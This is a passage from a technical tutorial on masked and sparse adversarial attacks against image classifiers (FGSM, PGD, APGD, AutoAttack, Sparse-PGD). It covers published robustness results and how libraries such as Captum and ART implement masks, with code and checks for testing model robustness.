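| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
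| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

The same MNIST design trained on ordinary images was 99.2% accurate on clean digits and 6.4% accurate under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about ten points lower under 20 steps of PGD than under FGSM. On MNIST, more starts strengthened the attack more than longer runs did, but 20 starts of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single long run.

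They based their case for trusting PGD on another experiment, in which they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the end points were far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients wouldn't find much higher losses than PGD does, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist.

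An element mask confines the search to a small part of the set that Mądry and colleagues explored, and their measurements don't establish that the losses cluster there too. Their conjecture also covers only attacks that use gradients. When Croce and Hein tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, the strongest single attack was Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for Croce and Hein's improved PGD with cross-entropy loss.

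### Adaptive steps and a better loss

That improved PGD is Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size, so the tester sets only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed interval. Each update adds a quarter of the previous movement to three quarters of the new projected step. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since then. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores with the full step size for at least 22 iterations before it starts to refine.

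On the curved score, PGD was stuck alternating between 0.25 and 0.50. Going back to the better point, 0.50, and halving the step to 0.125 leads to 0.375, where the score is −0.098, very close to the minimum. The same masking works for APGD because the momentum term only adds differences between earlier points, and those differences are zero at every frozen element.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD, only slightly lower than the 54.84% under the best fixed-step version. Replacing the loss made a bigger difference, lowering APGD's average to 48.53%.

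The replacement is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct label. The numerator is positive when the model is right, so raising the DLR pushes the model towards an error. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves the ratio alone, so the DLR avoids the saturation problem described earlier. One CIFAR-10 defence in their tests, by Atzmon and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67%, so the defence looked almost impregnable. With a targeted form of the DLR, APGD left 41.16%. The DLR needs at least three classes and the targeted form at least four, so a fraud detector with two labels can use neither. The plain difference between the two logits serves there.

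AutoAttack combines APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on the targeted DLR, Square Attack, and FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only 3 points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack's definition includes a norm and a valid range but no mask, so a tester who wants a masked version has to freeze the same elements in all four attacks.

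### The current L∞ record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by robust accuracy, initially measured with AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have generally non-zero gradients and use no randomness or optimisation loop to produce their output, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show why the choice of attack matters with a small test on 50 CIFAR-10 images. One model's robust accuracy was 58% under ordinary PGD and 52% under the two versions of APGD, a difference of three images.

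In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 was a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counts 98 defended models in this category, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. All these attacks could change every element, and RobustBench has no ranking for masked attacks.

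The order of the top two models depends on which attack is used to rank them. MeanSparse, which adds an extra operator to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel names it the most robust model on that basis. RobustBench ranks it second because APGD lowered its score to 73.10% after the testers replaced the operator's unhelpful gradient with that of a smoother approximation.

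## How software libraries apply the mask

Captum and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) both accept an element mask as an argument. Several other common attack libraries don't, so the tester has to wrap the model. Reading the code is useful in either case, because some implementation details weaken the attack or change frozen elements without raising an error.

### A masked attack in Captum

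This example uses PGD to change only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of a CIFAR-10 image. The model returns logits, `x` is an array of shape (1, 3, 32, 32) with values from 0 to 1, and `y` holds the correct label.

```python
import torch
from captum.robust import PGD

mask = torch.zeros_like(x)
mask[:, :, 12:20, 12:20] = 1

loss = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none")
attack = PGD(model, loss, lower_bound=0.0, upper_bound=1.0)
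x_adv = attack.perturb(x, radius=8/255, step_size=2/255, step_num=20,
                       target=y, random_start=True, mask=mask)
```

Captum's FGSM function multiplies the signed step by the mask. PGD calls that function once per step, with `step_size` as the step length and `radius` as the budget. It also masks the random start, which is off by default.

According to Captum's documentation, the mask must have the same shape as the input, including the batch dimension. Each example can therefore have its own mask. A tester can repeat one image 64 times and attack each copy with a different mask in a single call.

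Some models take several arrays (PyTorch calls them tensors), such as a camera image and a speed reading. The inputs and masks are then tuples, and a mask of zeros freezes a whole input:

```python
inputs = (image, speed)
mask = (torch.ones_like(image), torch.zeros_like(speed))
```

If the caller leaves out the second mask, FGSM returns only the image and raises no error, because the code pairs inputs with masks and stops at the end of the shorter list. PGD will usually crash at the second step, when it calls the model with an input missing.

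### Defaults that can spoil a test

If the tester supplies no loss function, Captum uses the negative logarithm of the model's output for the given label. This is cross-entropy if the model returns probabilities. If it returns logits, the attack ignores all but the correct logit, which it lowers only while it is positive. The logarithm of a negative logit z is undefined, but backpropagation only needs the derivative of the loss, −1/z, which is then positive, so the attack raises the correct logit when it should lower it.

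Captum's tutorial runs FGSM this way, with the default loss on a CIFAR-10 network that returns logits. The default loss causes little trouble here because the highest of ten logits is nearly always positive, so the single step starts in the right direction on images that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy falls from 57.2% to 3.0%. But on one picture of a truck, the step takes the correct logit from 13.05 to −0.07, and a further step with the same loss would push it back up. For PGD, the tutorial switches to cross-entropy, as in the example above. It also passes FGSM a normalised picture and PGD an unnormalised one, although the network expects normalised pictures. Checking the model's prediction on the exact array passed to the attack would reveal this mistake.

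The threshold described earlier, which treats gradients of 10⁻⁶ or less as zero, also applies to PGD. PGD contains its own FGSM object, so the setting to change is `attack.fgsm.zero_thresh`. Setting `attack.zero_thresh` has no effect.

The range limits are more dangerous in a masked test because Captum applies them to every element, frozen or free. Suppose a model's input combines an image, with values from 0 to 1, and a frozen speed reading of 50. With an upper limit of 1, the attack changes the speed to 1, and the model may well make an error for that reason alone. Restoring the original speed afterwards corrects the FGSM attack, which computes its only gradient before the limits apply, but not the PGD attack, which computes every gradient after the first with the speed at 1.

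The tester can avoid this by passing the speed through `additional_forward_args`, which Captum gives to the model without attacking or clipping it. This also works for inputs that have no gradient, such as whole-number category codes. If only some elements of a tensor are frozen, the tester can replace the attack's `bound` function with one that has separate limits for each element.

### Fractional masks and per-element budgets

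The code lets a tester put 0.5 in a mask, but the effect depends on the attack. In FGSM, a value of 0.5 halves the element's budget, so the element moves by ε/2. In PGD, it halves the random start and every step but leaves the radius unchanged, so the element's effective budget depends on the number of steps. With a radius of 0.10 and a step size of 0.02, an element with mask value 0.5 that starts at its original value can move 0.07 in seven steps and the full 0.10 in ten.

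Rescaling the input gives each element its own budget. The user chooses a positive scale sᵢ for each element, gives the attack u = x/s, and wraps the model so that it first multiplies its input by s. An L∞ radius of ε on u then lets xᵢ change by up to ε·sᵢ. With ε = 0.1 and scales of 1 and 0.5, the budgets are 0.1 and 0.05. The steps scale in the same way, so both elements need the same number of steps to cross their intervals. The range limits apply to u, so the user must divide them by s as well.

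Models with several inputs often need this, because Captum's PGD uses the same radius and step size for all tensors. A radius of 8/255 is standard for images, but it lets a speed in km/h change by only about 0.03 km/h. Choosing scales that make the inputs comparable is harder than coding them.

### What the L2 option does

Setting `norm="L2"` in Captum changes the projection and the random start but not the step. PGD still moves every free element by the same amount along the sign of its gradient, then shrinks the whole change if it is longer than the radius. Unlike the L2 step derived earlier, this step uses much of the perturbation budget on elements that barely affect the loss.

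The waste can reverse a comparison between masks. In the same four-feature logistic model, with an L2 budget of 0.26 and only feature 1 free, Captum's PGD moves that feature by 0.26 and lowers the logit to −0.02, so the attack succeeds. With all four features free and no random start, PGD ends up changing each feature by 0.13. The logit falls by 0.13 × 3.6 = 0.47, to 0.03, and the attack fails. PGD needs a budget of 0.278 to succeed in this second case, although a budget of 0.218 is enough for the best perturbation. A tester who trusted these results would conclude that freezing three features makes the model easier to attack, which is impossible.

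Captum draws the L2 random start over all d elements before applying the mask, so the start shrinks by the factor √(k/d) explained earlier. The code also handles batches incorrectly, because it draws one radius per example but aligns the radii with the last axis of the input instead of the batch axis. A single example works, but a larger batch normally gives an error. If the batch size equals the length of the last axis, as with 32 images that are 32 pixels wide, no error appears and each column of pixels gets its own radius.

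When the input consists of several tensors, Captum projects each one separately. Two tensors can each change by the full radius, so their combined change can be up to √2 times as long as the stated budget.

### Searching for the smallest budget

Captum's `MinParamPerturbation` class runs an attack with a series of values for one argument and returns the lowest value that causes a wrong prediction. When that argument is `radius` and the mask is included in the attack's other settings, the class estimates the smallest successful budget for that mask. It should receive one example at a time because, by default, it stops as soon as the model misclassifies any example in a batch.

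The search keeps the step size and step count fixed while the radius grows. Seven steps of 2/255 from the original input can't move an element by more than 14/255, so the attack is the same at every larger radius.

The class can try budgets in order or use binary search, which assumes that an attack that fails at one budget will fail at all smaller ones. FGSM violates this assumption on the curved score from the previous section, where it succeeds at budgets between 0.2 and 0.6 but fails at 1. A binary search from 0 to 2 would try 1, fail, and then try only larger budgets.

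For random restarts, `AttackComparator` can repeat an attack and record the best, average and worst results. Robust accuracy must be calculated from the worst results. The tutorial applied 100 random rotations to each of about 500 images. Average accuracy was 48.6%, but the network classified only 7.5% of the images correctly under all 100 rotations.

### Masks and budget arrays in ART

The fast gradient method in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) accepts a mask when it generates adversarial examples. It leaves any element with a mask value of zero unperturbed, according to the library's attack documentation, *art.attacks.evasion*. The same module includes an attack on video frames that works only with attacks that support masking, which its entry lists as the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method and PGD.

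The mask can have fewer dimensions than the input if NumPy, the array library, can broadcast it, or repeat it along the missing dimensions. One row of zeros and ones can cover a whole table. A 32-by-32 mask can cover all three colour channels of a batch of images if the channels come before the height and width. If the channels come last, the mask needs the shape (32, 32, 1).

The documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) defines only the mask value zero, so a tester shouldn't count on 0.5 having any particular effect. Fractional mask values are also unnecessary, because `eps` and the step size can each be an array or a single number. ART's projection function also accepts an array, so under L∞ each element can have its own budget.

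An array of budgets could also mean one radius for each example. In a pull request for version 1.18, GitHub's *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*, Élie Goudout kept the existing rule that limits on features take priority and proposed a documented way to set one radius per example. Giving `eps` the full shape of the input is safer when a batch has as many rows as columns. Goudout also reported that ART's L1 attack did not step in the best direction, which puts the whole change on the element with the largest gradient. Results under L1 may therefore differ between releases.

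Under L2, it matters whether a library applies the mask before or after normalising the gradient, as explained earlier. A user can check any installed version by freeing a single element in the middle of its range, running one L2 step of length 0.1 from the original input, and measuring the change. The change should be 0.1. A much smaller change means that the code normalised the full gradient before applying the mask.

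In ART's patch attacks, the argument with the same name instead marks the pixels where the centre of the patch may go, so the patch can cover pixels outside the mask.

### Libraries without a mask

The FGSM and PGD attacks in Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of image attacks, have no mask argument and take `eps` as a single number. CleverHans, an older library, has no mask argument in its PyTorch PGD either, judging by the copy in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*.

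SecML-Torch has constraints for range and for the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms, but none for a mask. *Source code for secmlt.optimization.constraints* includes a general constraint class that a tester could extend to multiply the perturbation by a mask. The library's L2 projection can shrink perturbations too much when the radius is below 1. With a radius of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.8 should be scaled to length 0.5, but the code multiplies it by 0.5 and returns one of length 0.4.

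Wrapping the model avoids most of these problems. The wrapper takes only the free elements as its input, inserts them into a stored copy of the original, and calls the real model:

```python
class FreeOnly(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, model, x, free):
        super().__init__()
        self.model, self.x, self.free = model, x.detach(), free

    def forward(self, z):
        full = self.x.clone()
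        full[:, self.free] = z.flatten(1)
        return self.model(full)

free = mask[0].bool()
z = x[:, free].reshape(len(x), 3, 8, 8)
z_adv = torchattacks.PGD(FreeOnly(model, x, free), eps=8/255,
                         alpha=2/255, steps=10)(z, y)
x_adv = x.clone()
x_adv[:, free] = z_adv.flatten(1)
```

The library receives only the 192 free elements as its input. It applies the random start, normalisation and projection to those elements, so there is no need to decide when to apply the mask, and enforcing range limits can't change a frozen element. Torchattacks expects four-dimensional images with values from 0 to 1. For a table, the wrapper can accept each free column on that scale and convert it back to its own units, which also sets a budget for each column.

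The example keeps the free elements in their 8-by-8 grid. The free elements of a scattered mask don't form a grid, so it makes no sense to use attacks that resize the image or smooth its gradient. FGSM and PGD don't depend on how the elements are arranged, so they work with any mask.

### Checks to run

These assertions continue the first Captum example. The model should be in evaluation mode because dropout, which switches off random units, would otherwise make two runs differ.

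```python
def run(m):
    torch.manual_seed(0)
    return attack.perturb(x, radius=8/255, step_size=2/255, step_num=20,
                          target=y, random_start=True, mask=m)

free = mask.bool()
x_adv = run(mask)

# the mask holds only zeros and ones
assert ((mask == 0) | (mask == 1)).all()
# frozen elements are identical before and after
assert torch.equal(x_adv[~free], x[~free])
# free elements stay within the budget
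assert (x_adv - x)[free].abs().max() <= 8/255 + 1e-6
# an all-ones mask reproduces the unmasked attack
assert torch.equal(run(torch.ones_like(x)), run(None))
# an all-zeros mask changes nothing
assert torch.equal(run(torch.zeros_like(x)), x)
```

The frozen elements should match the original input exactly, since adding zero causes no rounding error. If they don't, the likely causes are range limits or an unmasked random start. An inverted mask fails the all-ones check. The fixed seed gives both runs in that check the same random start, but some GPU operations still vary between runs, so it is best to run the check on a CPU.

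The budget check needs a small tolerance for rounding, and 10⁻⁶ suits values around 1. For an income of 50,000, the tolerance has to be larger because neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.004 apart. A step of 0.001 would leave that income unchanged, since the result rounds back to 50,000.

An attack that never changes the input passes all of these assertions, as does an L2 attack that uses only a quarter of its budget. Recording how far the free elements moved and how large their gradients were can help detect such problems, especially when robust accuracy looks too good. In one example from SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients*, PGD leaves robust accuracy at 1.00. The tutorial gives too small a step and a zero gradient as the possible causes, and its PGD run records the loss and the size of the gradient.

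## Letting the attack choose which elements to change

A tester who has no particular sticker or sensor in mind may want to fix only the size of the mask, say 20 pixels anywhere in the image, and let the attack look for the placement that does the most damage. This puts a second maximisation around the masked problem:

maximise, over every mask m with the allowed number of ones, the highest loss that any perturbation confined to m can reach.

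Sparse attacks try to solve this problem. On images, the mask m usually has one entry per pixel, shared by the three colour channels, so 20 free pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture are 60 free elements. Most sparse attacks limit only the number of changed pixels, so a chosen pixel may turn any colour.

### Why the search is hard

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and there are about 5.5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. Trying every such mask, at a billion masks a second, would take more than 10²⁵ years.

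The problem is hard because pixels interact in a neural network, not because there are so many masks. A pixel that doesn't raise the loss when changed alone may raise it a lot when changed together with another. A linear model has just as many masks, but each pixel's effect is independent of the others. The tester can therefore find the best mask exactly by calculating how much each pixel could raise the loss within its allowed range, sorting the pixels, and taking the top 20.

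The allowed set is also hard for gradient methods to search. Suppose the limit is 20 pixels, and two allowed perturbations each change 20 pixels with none in common. The point halfway between them changes 40 pixels, so it isn't allowed. PGD therefore can't move directly from one good mask to another in small steps without leaving the allowed set.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove that there is no set of pixels an attack can change to fool the network. Its program computes a lower bound on the correct label's lead that holds for a whole group of pixel sets at once. It discards the group if the bound is positive and splits it into smaller groups if not. With five free pixels in a 28-by-28 image, there are about 2.4 × 10¹² sets. The program proved robustness in 641 of 740 cases where no successful attack was already known, with a limit of half an hour per case. With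 three free pixels on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on four images out of five. The networks were small, mostly with a few thousand neurons or fewer. A proof for twenty pixels on a ResNet-18 is far out of reach, so testers have to rely on attacks, which can find a mask that fools the network but can't prove that none exists.

### Ranking elements by their gradients

The oldest shortcut is to score the elements and let the attack change only those with the highest scores. Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based saliency map attack of 2015 scored each element by how strongly changing it would raise the output for the target label and lower the outputs for the others. It changed the highest-scoring elements, then recomputed the scores. A version that needs less computation ranks the elements only once, at the clean input.

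Ranking elements by gradient size alone ignores how far each one can move. In the four-feature logistic model, feature 1's weight is twice feature 2's in magnitude. If feature 1 started at 0.1, lowering it to 0 would reduce the logit by only 0.2, while raising feature 2 from 0.4 to 1 would reduce it by 0.6. Multiplying each gradient by the available movement fixes this.

Combinations are a harder problem. Suppose that four elements start at 0 and can rise to 1, the attack may change two of them, and the loss rises by

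0.5δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ + 0.1δ₃ + 0.1δ₄ + 2δ₃δ₄

The gradients at the clean input are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the ranking frees elements 1 and 2 and gains 0.9. Freeing elements 3 and 4 instead would gain 2.2. Recomputing the gradient after each choice doesn't help, because element 2 is still the next best after element 1 is raised. Swapping one element at a time doesn't help either, because every mixed pair gains 0.6 or less, so a search has to replace both elements at once to find the better pair.

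Measurements on real networks suggest that such rankings are often poor. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the gradient's prediction for adding a pixel to the mask with the true effect on the margin, which is the correct label's lead over the next best. On nine CIFAR-10 models trained for L∞ or L2 robustness, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two robust ImageNet models, the pixels in the top 0.1% of the ranking were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. A full change of colour is a big step, and the gradient's straight-line estimate was worst for the pixels with the steepest gradients.

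The same paper tested GreedyPixel, an attack that sets pixels one at a time in an order chosen from the clean input and then kept fixed. With 20 pixels, those nine models kept 48% to 69% robust accuracy under GreedyPixel, compared with 5% to 14% under the ensemble described below. The fixed order probably contributed to this gap, though it may not be the only reason.

### Searches that revise the mask

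PGD₀ (Croce and Hein, 2019) is the most direct extension of PGD. It takes a gradient step on the whole image and then projects the result so that only the allowed number of pixels change. Its weakness is that each projection resets the changes to pixels outside the mask to zero, while pixels inside the mask keep the changes they have built up. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) reports that PGD₀ is very likely to get stuck in a local maximum.

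SAIF separates the perturbation into a mask and a set of values. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) describes the mask as soft, with a limit on the sum of its entries, and the values as having an L∞ limit. SAIF updates both with the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the best allowed point under a linear approximation and moves part of the way there. According to Zhong and Liu, SAIF also gets stuck and does badly against adversarially trained models.

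Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It swaps randomly chosen pixels in the mask for others, sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the swap only if the attack's loss improves. It starts by replacing 80% of the mask at once, for example 16 of 20 pixels, and replaces fewer later. The four-element example required large swaps like these early ones. The search often takes thousands of model evaluations per image.

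### Sparse-PGD step by step

Zhong and Liu's attack borrows SAIF's separation and writes the perturbation as

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a proposed change for every element, including those the mask currently freezes. To make the choice of pixels something that gradients can adjust, the attack also keeps a real-valued score for each pixel, written m̃. One run goes like this:

1. Draw random values for p and m̃.
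2. Pass the scores through a sigmoid, σ, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Set m to 1 at the 20 highest and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Compute the loss at x + p ⊙ m and its gradient g with respect to δ.
4. Move p by a step of 0.25 along the sign of its gradient, and clip it so that x + p stays in the valid range.
5. Move the scores along their own gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and choose the top 20 again.
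6. Stop if the model errs. If the mask hasn't changed for three iterations in a row, draw new random scores.
7. Return to line 3.

Line 5 needs a workaround because the top-20 selection has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu apply the selection when they compute the loss but ignore it when they compute the gradient. The gradient for a pixel's score is then g·p, summed over the pixel's colour channels, times the slope of the sigmoid. For a frozen pixel, the summed g·p is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the attack unfroze the pixel and applied the change stored in p.

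Line 4 can use either of two rules for the gradient of p. The projected rule uses g ⊙ m, so only the pixels in the current mask move. The unprojected rule uses g ⊙ σ(m̃). Since σ is always positive and the step uses only signs, this rule moves every element by the full step, whether or not it is in the mask.

This example shows one iteration on four greyscale pixels, two of them free, with a score step of length 0.5. No value reaches the end of its range.

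| Pixel | Score before | m before | p before | g | Score after | m after | p after, projected | p after, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Pixel 3 has a large gradient and a waiting change in the right direction, so its score rises and it replaces pixel 2 in the mask. Pixel 3 enters with its old value of 0.50 under the projected rule and with 0.75 under the unprojected rule. The unprojected rule also helps with pixel 4. Its waiting change is in the wrong direction, which keeps its score low, and only the unprojected rule starts to correct that change. The projected rule is better at refining the current mask and the unprojected rule at trying others, but neither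 works better on every model.

Zhong and Liu added the attack's parts one at a time, using the projected rule on a model trained for L1 robustness. PGD₀ without restarts left the model with 49.4% robust accuracy. Separating p from m weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random redraws lowered it further to 18.1%. So the separation is of little use unless the attack can also move the mask.

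### Patches, rows and columns

The same method can place whole shapes. The attack scores positions instead of individual pixels, picks the best ones, and lets every pixel the shape covers there change. Each row or column gets one score, and square patches get one score for each position where the patch fits inside the image. A transposed convolution places a copy of the shape at each chosen position, and clipping the resulting mask to 1 handles overlaps. The shape can be any pattern of zeros and ones, including a star or a letter.

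These searches are much smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 rows and 784 positions for a 5-by-5 patch, so a tester could run masked PGD on every possible mask for a single row or patch. But two 3-by-3 patches can be placed in about 400,000 ways.

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 93.9% on clean images to 1.7% when the attack could place one 5-by-5 patch. Zhong and Liu also combined shapes with an L∞ budget to make what they call adversarial watermarks. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, an ordinary network had 83.0% clean accuracy. A circle of 208 pixels lowered this to 44.2% at a budget of 8/255 and to 8.8% at 64/255. A letter A of 1,747 pixels lowered it to 2.0% at 8/255, so a larger mask can make up for a smaller budget.

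### Results with 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. Unlike AutoAttack, the ensemble uses plain cross-entropy and constant step sizes, because adaptive steps, momentum and the DLR loss brought no improvement here.

The table gives robust accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set for seven of their models.

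| Model | Clean | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet trained under L∞ | 92.4% | 26.9% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| ResNet-18 trained under L2 | 89.8% | 17.2% | 48.0% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| PreActResNet-18 trained under L1 | 80.7% | 39.8% | 55.6% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
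| PreActResNet-18 trained with PGD₀ | 90.0% | 61.1% | 67.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 84.9% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The last two are PreActResNet-18 networks trained on Sparse-PGD examples. sAT uses standard adversarial training, and sTRADES uses TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. Both train with only 20 attack iterations per batch, which is feasible because Sparse-PGD works reasonably well with so few. Sparse-RS needs more iterations, and training against it gave trivial robustness. The attack is also allowed to change more pixels in training than in the test (120 instead of 20, according to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*).

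Robustness in one norm transfers poorly to this test. L∞ training covers changes of up to 8/255 everywhere, but here a colour value may change by about 32 times as much. The two sets of allowed changes hardly overlap, so the drop from 92.4% to 5.9% is unsurprising. L1 training transfers somewhat better, although the model starts from a lower clean accuracy. The L1 budget limits the sum of all changes, here to 12, which is enough to recolour at least four pixels completely, so training included some concentrated perturbations.

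The model trained with PGD₀ is a different case because it was trained and tested on the same kind of perturbation. Its accuracy is 61.1% against PGD₀ but only 4.5% against the ensemble. It learned to resist the perturbations that PGD₀ finds, but PGD₀ misses most of the ones that fool the model.

Robustness from training against scattered pixel changes carries over only partly to patches. An sTRADES model trained against scattered changes kept 26.7% accuracy when attacked with one 5-by-5 patch, while one trained against such patches kept 55.9%.

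### How close the search gets to the worst mask

Zhong and Liu's patch results also show that 61.7% is probably far too high for sTRADES. Two 3-by-3 patches cover at most 18 pixels, so a 20-pixel limit allows every perturbation that the patches allow. The patch version of the ensemble reduced the accuracy of the model trained on scattered pixels to 46.7%. If this is the same network, as the identical clean accuracy of 89.8% suggests, its true 20-pixel robust accuracy is at most 46.7%.

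The ImageNet-100 results have a wider gap. The sAT network has 86.2% clean accuracy and keeps 61.2% when the ensemble may change any 200 pixels. A network with the same clean accuracy, also trained on scattered pixels, keeps only 10.0% against two 10-by-10 patches, which cover at most 200 pixels. On the ordinary ImageNet-100 network, scattered pixels are the stronger attack, as expected, leaving 0.0% accuracy compared with 4.0% for patches. The patch attack, which has fewer options, did better only on the models trained against Sparse-PGD. This is probably because the training spoils the gradients that Sparse-PGD uses to find pixels, while placing two patches requires far less searching.

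*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that on sAT and sTRADES the gradient ranked candidate pixels in roughly the wrong order. Sparse-PGD has no protection against this because it accepts every step, including those that make the attack worse. In the paper's idealised example, an image has 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, and the attack needs ten of those among the 20 it changes. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps.

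The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search, uses the gradient to propose swaps but keeps a swap only if it improves the true loss. It follows the gradient more closely when removing pixels than when adding them, because the contribution of a pixel already in the mask is often easier to predict. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, it cut the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 58.0%, compared with 61.3% for Sparse-AutoAttack, while using less than half of Sparse-AutoAttack's maximum computation. When it accepted every swap, robust accuracy rose to 87.2%. In 17 of 18 settings, it was stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack or within one point of it.

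A reduction from 61.3% to 58.0% is small compared with the patch result of 46.7%. Anyone who reports a score for scattered pixels should therefore also test patches of the same total size, at least on models with sparse adversarial training.

### Learned masks and other recent attacks

The face-protection method in *Location Matters* chooses its mask using Sparse-PGD's selection method. It changes up to 5% of the pixels in a 512-by-512 photograph, or 13,107 pixels, and shifts each of their colour values by at most 0.05. The perturbation disturbs the encoder of the image generator that someone might tune on the photographs, rather than causing a wrong label.

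The choice of pixels strongly affects the result. Similarity between generated and real faces was 0.07 with a learned mask and 0.68 with a random mask of the same size, which is close to the 0.71 measured without any protection in the main experiment. Mask size also matters. Similarity was 0.62 when the learned mask covered 2% of the pixels and 0.28 when it covered 4%. The method penalises crowding around the eyes, nose and mouth, where changes are most visible. Removing this penalty lowered similarity further, to 0.02, but the mask then gathered around the eyes and nose.

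The protection is easy to undo. On another set of faces, mild JPEG compression raised similarity from 0.09 to 0.66, about the same as for unprotected photographs. Blurring or resizing had a similar effect.

Some recent work replaces the fixed number of changed pixels with a penalty or a different kind of limit. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) subtracts a penalty for changing many pixels or groups of pixels from the attack's objective. The tester sets the weight of the penalty and the optimisation determines how many pixels change, which makes it harder to compare models at exactly 20 pixels. *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* limits the total change and varies how much of it the attack may concentrate in one place. It finds differences between attacks that a single test without a cap on concentration misses.

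*SegPAR* (2026) applies sparse attacks to semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. Its attack is decision-based, meaning it has access only to the predicted labels, so it can't use gradients to rank pixels.

### Worst masks and fixed masks

A worst-mask test chooses a mask separately for each image, so its score can be much lower than that of any fixed mask. Suppose there are ten images and ten possible masks, and each image is vulnerable through exactly one mask, a different one for each image. Every fixed mask then gives 90% robust accuracy, but a perfect worst-mask attack gives 0%.

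A model that withstood every 20-pixel mask would also withstand any sticker or dead patch of sensor that covers no more than 20 pixels. But a model that scores 0% in a worst-mask test may still withstand changes to the top-left corner, so a tester who cares about that corner has to fix the mask there. A model that survives a sparse attack may also still fail against a particular sticker, because the attack may have missed that mask, as happened in the two-patch results.

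The mask that a sparse attack returns is also weak evidence of which pixels matter most. The attack stops at the first combination of pixels it finds that changes the prediction. There may be many others, and a different random start may lead to one of them.

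## Attacks confined to an image region or to one sensor

When testers know which image region or sensor an attacker could change, they can fix the mask to those inputs and run FGSM or PGD on them, without searching for the most vulnerable pixels.

### Drawing the region

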